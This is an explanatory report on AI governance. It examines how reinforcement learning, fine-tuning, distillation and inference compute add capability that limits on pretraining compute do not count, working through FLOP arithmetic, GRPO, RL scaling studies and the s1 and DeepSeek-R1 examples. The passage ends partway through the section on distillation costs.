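# How reinforcement learning, post-training and inference compute escape limits on pretraining compute

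## What a limit on pretraining compute counts and leaves out

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Several governments have classified models by this total. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Some drafts of international agreements would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of compute.

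The reasoning behind these rules came from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large dataset. Developers can also make a model more capable in other ways, both before and after its release. Laws differ in how much of the later training they count toward total compute, and a limit on pretraining alone counts none of it.

### How developers make a language model

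A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to calculate what is likely to come next in a text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its successor GPT-4 has about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

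During pretraining, the computer goes through the text and, at each position, calculates a probability for every possible next token. It then compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a "base model". It can continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant because a plausible continuation of a question is often a list of further questions.

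Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on a much smaller collection of worked examples, such as instructions paired with good answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at a task, known as rollouts, rather than from worked answers. A scorer grades the rollouts, and the developer changes the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the scorer can be a program that checks the result. For a vaguer goal like helpfulness, it is often a reward model, a second model that the developer has trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) lists solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless among the things that Anthropic's models learn at this stage. Post-training is everything after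 pretraining that changes the weights.

Developers then release the model. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model or train it further. Running a model, called inference, doesn't change its weights, but a user can still spend more computation on a question by letting the model write a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts. An engineer can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, or copies of itself to work with.

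### Two rules for counting

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives two rules of thumb that cover most of the arithmetic. A model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token to train and about 2N FLOP per token to generate text. Processing a token takes about 2N FLOP because the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Training also requires a backward pass through the network to work out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much compute as the first pass and brings the total to about 6N.

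A model called Chinchilla gives a convenient example. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained it with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

According to "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", Chinchilla's training run was meant to match the compute budget of Gopher, an older and larger model. The paper gives that budget as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, so the rule's estimate for Chinchilla is within a few per cent of the intended figure.

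Generating text with Chinchilla takes 2 FLOP per token for each of its 70 billion parameters, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The compute used to pretrain the model could produce about 4 billion such answers. More generally, training takes about three times as much compute per token as generation, so a model's users match its pretraining compute once they have generated three tokens for every token it trained on. One person will never generate nearly that much text, but the customers of a popular service may.

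Both rules leave out the work a model does to process the preceding text as it generates more, and this work grows with the length of the text. Under the formula from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, the extra work equals the basic 2N once the text has about twelve times as many tokens as the network's width, or roughly 98,000 tokens for a network 8,192 numbers wide. Long reasoning and long agent sessions therefore take more compute per token than 2N suggests. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, N should be the number of parameters used for that token.

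### Scaling laws

Counting FLOP is useful because the total is related to what a model can do. Researchers found this relationship, described by scaling laws, by training many models of different sizes and measuring each one's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts unseen text. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the detailed shape of the network hardly mattered. A developer could therefore train a few small models, extend the trend, and predict the loss of a huge one before paying to train it.

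Two years later, the recommended split of compute between model size and data changed. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on over four times as much data with the same compute budget. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

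That result is usually presented as a finding about efficiency, but it also matters for regulation, because two models with the same FLOP total differed clearly in ability just because the budget was divided better for one of them. More generally, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that scaling laws hold algorithms and data quality fixed, while in practice both are improving quickly.

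The 20-to-1 ratio minimizes only the training compute needed to reach a given loss. Many developers now go far past it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because training a small model for longer takes more compute at the start but less each time the model is used. So training compute and inference compute were already partly interchangeable before anyone built models that reason at length.

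### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the fullest early argument for regulating by training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They observed that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They also described practical advantages over other measures. Developers have to plan model size and the amount of data in advance, so they can estimate compute before the run begins. Using less compute with the same algorithms makes the model worse, which discourages cheating, whereas a developer can lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without giving up much. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms and university groups. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million.

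In principle, outsiders can also check the figure. One of Nvidia's A100 chips performs 312 trillion operations a second at full speed, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, Chinchilla's pretraining would take about 3,100 chip-weeks, or a thousand chips for about three weeks. A cloud company that knows how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, can calculate an upper limit on the run's compute without seeing the customer's code or data. Regulators have made little use of this so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves.

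Timing matters most to those who want to forbid dangerous models outright. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but its draft agreement would instead ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, and the institute argues that by then it may be impossible to contain the model.

Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and wanted thresholds to serve only as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of each model's abilities would then determine which safeguards its developer must adopt. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) gives compute a similar role, identifying which models should face requirements such as reporting and evaluation. Much of the criticism of thresholds applies more strongly to a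 treaty limit that stands alone than to a filter followed by evaluations.

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for counting only pretraining compute. First, scaling laws describe performance as a function of pretraining compute, and there was no comparable evidence for a total that included fine-tuning. Second, fine-tuning used little compute, usually around 1% of the pretraining amount and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Third, developers, often at downstream companies, fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, so recounting compute for every version would be a heavy burden.

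The first reason reflected the state of research, the second reflected how developers spent their money at the time, and the third is an administrative problem that remains. Epoch AI, a research group, and policy staff at Google DeepMind wrote together that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, and that the simple proxy has become increasingly unreliable since. Heim and Koessler had themselves warned that pretraining might become less decisive, but they expected any such change to be gradual.

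### Putting other gains on the same scale

Comparing later improvements with pretraining requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as another technique.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and it answers 40% of a test's questions correctly. A new technique lifts the score to 55%. Without the technique, the developer would have needed a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to score 55%. The compute-equivalent gain is the second total divided by the first, which is 5. (Both models should divide their budgets between size and data in the best way, or the comparison flatters one of them.)

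Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results for techniques that developers add after pretraining. Most techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20, while the extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had used roughly twenty times the compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of Toolformer's pretraining compute.

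Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own to get these figures. Many are lower bounds, and they place little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies only to a particular test. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that went through both supervised fine-tuning and RL, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks, so it was not equivalent overall to a model with 3,900 times the training. Pretraining tends to improve everything a little, whereas a later technique may improve one skill enormously, so the narrowness of these gains offers little reassurance to a regulator worried about one dangerous skill.

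### One input among several

A pretraining threshold limits only the FLOP a developer uses in the first stage of training. The finished system's capabilities also depend on later training, any outputs the developer used from other models, and the computation and tools available at run time. Better algorithms and data can increase the gains from all of these, including pretraining. A developer that has reached the limit can therefore keep improving its product without using more pretraining compute.

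Measuring pretraining loss instead of compute would close only part of this gap. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies compare pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Loss would register a better algorithm, which a FLOP count misses. But loss does not depend on the RL stage, as Kaplan noted in reply, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objected that it therefore misses "at least half the picture". In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) pointed out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to RL. Still, pretraining is far from finished as a source of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate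 that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

Critics of thresholds often confuse two failures. In one, a developer, or someone else on its behalf, uses a great deal of computation that the rule does not count. In the other, the extra ability takes so little computation that counting it would change nothing.

Some compute goes uncounted because of how a limit defines training compute. If a model with 7 billion parameters learns from a trillion tokens of text written by Chinchilla, its training takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP by the 6N rule, and its developer would declare that figure. Writing the text took Chinchilla another 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 2N rule, more than three times as much. Adding Chinchilla's own training brings the total to about eighteen times the declared figure. Epoch AI notes the same kind of omission for reward models, which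 can take a lot of computation to build and run. A regulator can respond by widening the definition and demanding the records. It then has to decide how far back to count and how to treat a teacher model that has already served many other purposes, but all of this computation ran on chips and can in principle be added up.

Even if a limit counted all compute accurately, developers could still add capabilities that take little compute. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and then 0.1% as much to train the model to use tools, the total is 1.001 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate cap on post-training compute would not prevent this either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and their verification, and only one sets a strict limit on post-training compute. That limit is 10²³ FLOP, a hundred times what the tool training would use. Some techniques need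 no training at all. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 26 on one language benchmark from placing a few solved examples before the question.

Counting FLOP can't by itself address capability gains that take little compute. Evaluators can test the finished system with its tools attached, as Heim and Koessler recommended. Regulators can also set the threshold lower to leave a margin, which Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. If the worrying level of ability lies at 10²⁵ FLOP of plain pretraining, and later techniques are likely to multiply the effect of compute by 5, the threshold should be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The weakness of this approach is that the margin has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

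None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys attaches any obligation to inference. A broader rule could count the inference compute of a company that serves millions of people, which may exceed what the company used for training. But a single user who uses a hundred times the normal compute on one 1,000-token answer from Chinchilla uses only about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly one part in 40 million of the pretraining run. That is too little for any plausible compute threshold to cover, even if the answer is dangerous.

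## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used one, in September 2024. Developers train these models mainly by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. How much a limit on pretraining compute misses depends on how much compute RL uses, how much ability it adds, and whether the pretrained model caps what RL can achieve.

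### One training step

Many published recipes resemble Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Each training step begins with a batch of problems. In most of its experiments, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used 48 mathematics problems per step and had the model attempt each one 16 times. These attempts, called rollouts, differ because the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates. A program then ignores the reasoning in each rollout and compares only the final answer with the known solution, assigning a reward of, say, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

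A reward on its own says little, because a right answer to an easy problem is unremarkable. GRPO therefore compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same problem and calculates its "advantage":

advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r + ε)

Here r is the reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and only the first attempt succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The other possible outcomes work out as follows:

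| Right answers out of four | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The computer then adjusts the weights to make each token more likely if its rollout had a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage was negative. GRPO also limits how much changing any token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update, because the rollouts came from the old weights and become a poor guide once the model has changed a lot. The next step starts with new problems and the new weights.

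As the table shows, a rare success counts for more than a common one, and a problem that the model always or never solves provides no training signal. Khatri and colleagues left such problems out of each update and permanently removed any that the model solved at least 90% of the time. A model with random weights would almost never reach a right answer, so RL for language models depends on pretraining to produce the first successes.

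### Counting the computation

By the 2N and 6N rules, each token takes 8N FLOP if the developer trains once on every rollout, with 2N for generation and 6N for the update. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 768 rollouts per step, each up to about 14,300 tokens long. That comes to at most 11 million tokens and 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per step. Chinchilla's pretraining compute would be enough for more than 800,000 such steps.

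In practice, the split between generation and updates depends on the recipe. If the developer throws away half the rollouts before the update, generation rises to 40% of the total. Some recipes run each finished rollout through the current model and a frozen reference copy, at 2N FLOP per token each, which lowers generation to a sixth of the total. A learned reward model also uses compute. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held the FLOP budget roughly fixed and varied how they divided it. The best runs used about 72% of the FLOP for updates with simple rule-based rewards, but only about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter reward model graded the reasoning, because the grading took up part of the budget. The runs were small and trained only a small set of added weights, and Wilhelm and Kao don't claim that either share is best in general.

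Generating rollouts takes up a much larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. Khatri and colleagues assigned 64 of their 80 chips to generating rollouts and 16 to updating the weights. If the 64 chips did a quarter of the arithmetic, each did only about a twelfth as much as each training chip. This is because a model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. During the update, all the tokens of a rollout already exist, so the chip can process them together and use each weight many times each time it fetches it.

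*RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how long each stage of RL training took in practice. Rollouts, which resemble ordinary use of a model, accounted for over 80% of the time on coding tasks but only 30–40% on some video tasks, where answers are short. Uneven lengths waste further time because chips that finish early often have to wait for the longest rollouts. In one mathematics workload, the median output was about 8,400 tokens and the longest was 32,000. A FLOP count therefore understates RL's share of the cost.

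### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 along with a paper that Khatri and colleagues call the first comprehensive study of training reasoning models mainly by RL. They report that R1-Zero, a version trained with RL alone after pretraining, used 100,000 chip-hours of RL on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

Converting those hours into FLOP requires an assumption about utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the H800's peak as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They put utilisation during RL at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10%, which both ranges allow:

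100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.10 ≈ 3.6 × 10²² FLOP

The two ranges together run from 4 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²² FLOP. The 3.75% figure compares chip-hours and implies about 2.7 million chip-hours of pretraining. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation during pretraining, and at 25% it comes to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1-Zero's RL therefore used about 1.5% as many FLOP as its pretraining.

Heim and Koessler estimate that developers usually spend around 1% as much on fine-tuning as on pretraining, which would have looked about right for this model. Even at the highest utilisation, the whole RL run would also have stayed under 10²³ FLOP, the only strict post-training cap among recent treaty proposals.

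### How gains grow with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues wanted to do for RL what scaling laws had done for pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments and found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve when they plot it against the logarithm of RL compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and R(C) is the rate after RL compute C. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model with an R₀ of 20%, an A of 60%, a C_mid of 4,000 chip-hours and a B of 2 reaches 40% after 4,000 chip-hours, 52% after 8,000 and nearly 58% after 16,000, and further doublings add little.

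They tested the law by fitting the curve to the first part of a run, then continuing training to check the prediction. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used data up to 50,000 chip-hours to predict the result at 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the actual curve levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, predicted 100% from the same data. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they extrapolated from 16,000 hours to 45,000, and the match was again close. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of about two percentage points on the ceiling.

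These forecasts are good, but they cover only a factor of two or three in compute, whereas pretraining laws have held over many orders of magnitude. They also predict performance on unseen problems from the same collection that the model trained on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model and predicted its scores on a range of benchmarks up to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. A straight line on the logarithmic scale fitted one of their two runs better than an S-curve did, so that run showed no clear sign of a ceiling.

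The ceiling on what RL can achieve with a pretrained model depends on the training method, so a limit on pretraining doesn't fix it. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one experiment just by using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, although early progress was slower. A regulator can't calculate the ceiling from the amount of pretraining compute, and even the developer can't calculate it until part of the RL run is complete.

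The pretrained model still matters a great deal. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study both stages together, since they could afford to vary the compute for each. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of written-out analysis, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. Their results fit this law:

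success rate = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference level. The first term means that a model with lower pretraining loss performs better after the same amount of RL. The second means that each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance by a constant amount, which is larger for models pretrained on more data. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

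A binding limit on pretraining compute would therefore weaken RL in two ways, because models would start RL at a lower level of performance and improve more slowly. Khatri and colleagues saw something similar when their larger model outperformed their 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer under such a limit could still improve a model further with more RL.

It is less clear how a developer would divide its compute if it were free to choose. Shen and colleagues calculated that the best share for RL rises with the total budget, from about 20% to 28% across the model sizes they examined. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but in its model the best RL share rises and then falls as the budget grows. The chess budgets reached only 10²¹ FLOP, so neither result is a safe guide to runs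 100,000 times larger.

### How large RL has become at the leading labs

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and the evidence on the largest models is mostly indirect. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training for o1 took less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o. It also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of the total. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1, and Khatri and colleagues report a similar jump between two generations of xAI's Grok. Tenfold growth every few months could not have lasted long, because two years of it would mean roughly a millionfold increase.

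The most direct report for 2026 comes from Digital Applied (2026), an agency with a blog on AI development. It reports that Cursor, a maker of coding software, disclosed using more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. The account is second-hand, and Cursor is not one of the companies that train the largest models. The report therefore makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that RL compute now rivals pretraining compute at some leading labs.

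There is better evidence on how much capability developers have added without a new pretraining run. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives these results:

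| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o (November version) | November 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |

(The scores Lorica quoted for GPT-4o and o3 differ from these by two or three points.) If SemiAnalysis is right about the base model, OpenAI gained 20 points on the index without a new pretraining run, five times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A rule based on pretraining compute would have treated the last four models in the table as the same. The comparison overstates RL's contribution, because the later models also think for longer when they answer and had other kinds of post-training.

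The best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links this to the rise of reasoning models, but the speedup began about five months before o1-preview was released, so RL for reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and warned that other fields may not have sped up as much.

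RL on one subject can unpredictably improve or worsen a model's performance on others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A regulator who knows what a developer trained a model on still has to test the finished model on other subjects.

### Whether RL creates abilities

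Some researchers think that RL teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Others think it only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of only 0.1% but a pass@1024 of 64%, so a model that almost always fails on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed at least once when sampled many times.

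In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that RL raises pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt, but that the original model matches or beats the RL-trained one when both get many attempts. They concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the model already prefers. Liu and colleagues responded by training a small model with RL for much longer, and found that this widened the range of problems it could solve. Wen and colleagues objected to the measure, because with enough attempts a model may reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. They showed that grading the reasoning as well can change the comparison.

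Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in their models. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 went up and pass@1024 went down. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also compared the strategies in 16 solutions per question before and after RL. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later solutions used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the earlier 16. In one programming problem, all 16 original solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a faster search.

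A strategy missing from 16 samples might still have appeared in a thousand, so this doesn't prove that RL created a new one. Cheng and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that changing how often a system picks its existing strategies is enough to explain both outcomes. Pass@k at large k depends mostly on problems with a success rate near 1 in k. It rises if RL makes the right strategy more common on those problems and falls if RL makes it rarer.

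Shen and colleagues could examine RL's effects more closely in chess because they could calculate the model's probability for every legal move. They found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves. For the larger models, more RL did little to improve pass@16, and more pretraining often helped more.

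The evidence favours a modest version of the reliability view. RL mostly reinforces behaviour that the model already has some probability of producing, as expected of a method that can't reward a success until one occurs. But it can also find solutions so rare that nobody would have seen them in normal use.

If RL only makes the base model's existing abilities more reliable, a pretraining limit also limits what RL can achieve, and a tester could look for hidden abilities by sampling the base model thousands of times. But the limit is loose, because for a user who needs a working answer on the first attempt, a rise in success rate from 0.1% to 60% amounts to a new capability. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, and at 99% per step it completes 82%. If RL instead creates new abilities, tests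 of the base model would miss them, and the regulator would have to test again after RL.

### Whether RL scales poorly

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that scaling up RL is a very inefficient way to improve language models, and that its main benefit is to let them make good use of longer chains of thought. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is a detailed reply.

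Ord's estimate came from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using about 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times more RL compute to match the effect of 100 times more inference compute. Later charts comparing o1, o3 and GPT-5 seemed to fit the same pattern.

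To measure the effect of longer thinking, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model that was probably its base. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Only 6 of those points remained when both models wrote answers of the same length, and the other 28 came from chains of thought up to 30 times as long.

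Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information RL provides. A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit for an entire rollout, which may run to a million tokens on difficult tasks, whereas pretraining gives it feedback on every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, another of Ord's essays, estimates that RL provides roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

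According to Ord, RL was still worth doing because developers had started with so little RL compute. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only about 9% to total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought, based on a chart without numbers, that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025. He also thought the other leading labs were close behind.

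Epoch AI accepted that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs, but doubted the estimate of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and the slopes rested on only a few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe, for instance, improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on the same kind of chart. Epoch AI added that RL enables models to do some tasks that the earlier model couldn't have done with any amount of thinking, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

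The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different scales of RL. Epoch AI's earlier finding was that reasoning training produced far larger gains per FLOP than pretraining at o1's scale, while Ord's claim concerns RL that is as large as pretraining. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a similar gain, the gain per FLOP shrinks as RL grows. Information per FLOP is also a poor measure of value, since much of what a model learns from an extra page of text has no bearing on whether it can solve a hard problem.

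Ord's forecast is harder to judge. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, but Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. Because pretraining was also improving, this year's rapid progress doesn't show that RL kept scaling well.

If Ord is right about the slope, large gains from RL require compute on the scale of pretraining, which a rule that counts all training would cover. Much of the remaining gain would come from using more compute to run the model, which neither a pretraining limit nor a post-training cap covers. But poor returns wouldn't keep developers from using RL under a pretraining limit. Ord compared RL with other ways to spend the same money, and a developer that has reached the limit can't spend it on more pretraining.

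If Epoch AI is right that methods are improving quickly, a fixed cap on post-training compute would allow more capability each year.

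## Fine-tuning, distillation and training on model outputs

RL uses most of its compute to search for solutions that work. A developer that already has good solutions can skip the search and train a model to imitate them, which takes far less compute. The solutions may come from people, from a stronger model, or from the model itself when it generates a longer chain of reasoning than usual.

### Fine-tuning on a few chosen examples

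Supervised fine-tuning takes the usual 6N FLOP per token, so training on a small set of worked answers takes very little compute. In early 2025 two groups tested how few examples would teach a model to reason at length. In one of these studies, *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) had a Google Gemini reasoning model write solutions to 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and of good quality. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition before the training and 15 afterwards, or 17 if the software made it keep thinking when it would otherwise have stopped.

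The training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the chips' full speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, that is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Alibaba had pretrained the model on about 18 trillion tokens, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6N rule, so the fine-tuning added less than one part in 100,000. A post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP would allow 4,000 such runs.

Choosing the examples well mattered more than having many of them. The model solved 11 problems when trained on 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool, and 16 when trained on all 59,000. In *LIMO: Less Is More for Reasoning*, Ye and colleagues (2025) reached 57% by training the same starting model on 817 examples. They argued that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and only needed to see how to use it in a long solution. If so, the method should work poorly on subjects that pretraining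 covered thinly. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

### How distillation works

The s1 experiment was a small example of distillation because Gemini wrote the solutions. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's text, the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, or the teacher's grades for the student's own attempts.

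Suppose a passage begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 8%. A student that learns from text sees one sampled word, usually "Canberra". A student that learns from probabilities sees all the numbers, so it also learns that "Sydney" is the most likely mistake. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) notes that both methods train toward the same goal on average. The difference is that probabilities carry more information per token. In an early demonstration that Epoch AI describes, a student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, using 3% of the teacher's training compute.

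In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher grades every token:

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives "Canberra" 50% and "Sydney" 45%, and then writes "Sydney", the reward is ln(0.08 / 0.45) = −1.73. For "Canberra" it would have been ln(0.90 / 0.50) = +0.59. Training then updates the weights as in RL, but with a separate score for every token instead of one for the whole attempt. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a small model got a question about ice cubes in a frying pan wrong because it ignored the melting and treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's scores were lowest at the phrases where the reasoning first went wrong. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from what came before.

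The 2N and 6N rules give the cost per token. N_T is the size of the teacher and N_S the size of the student:

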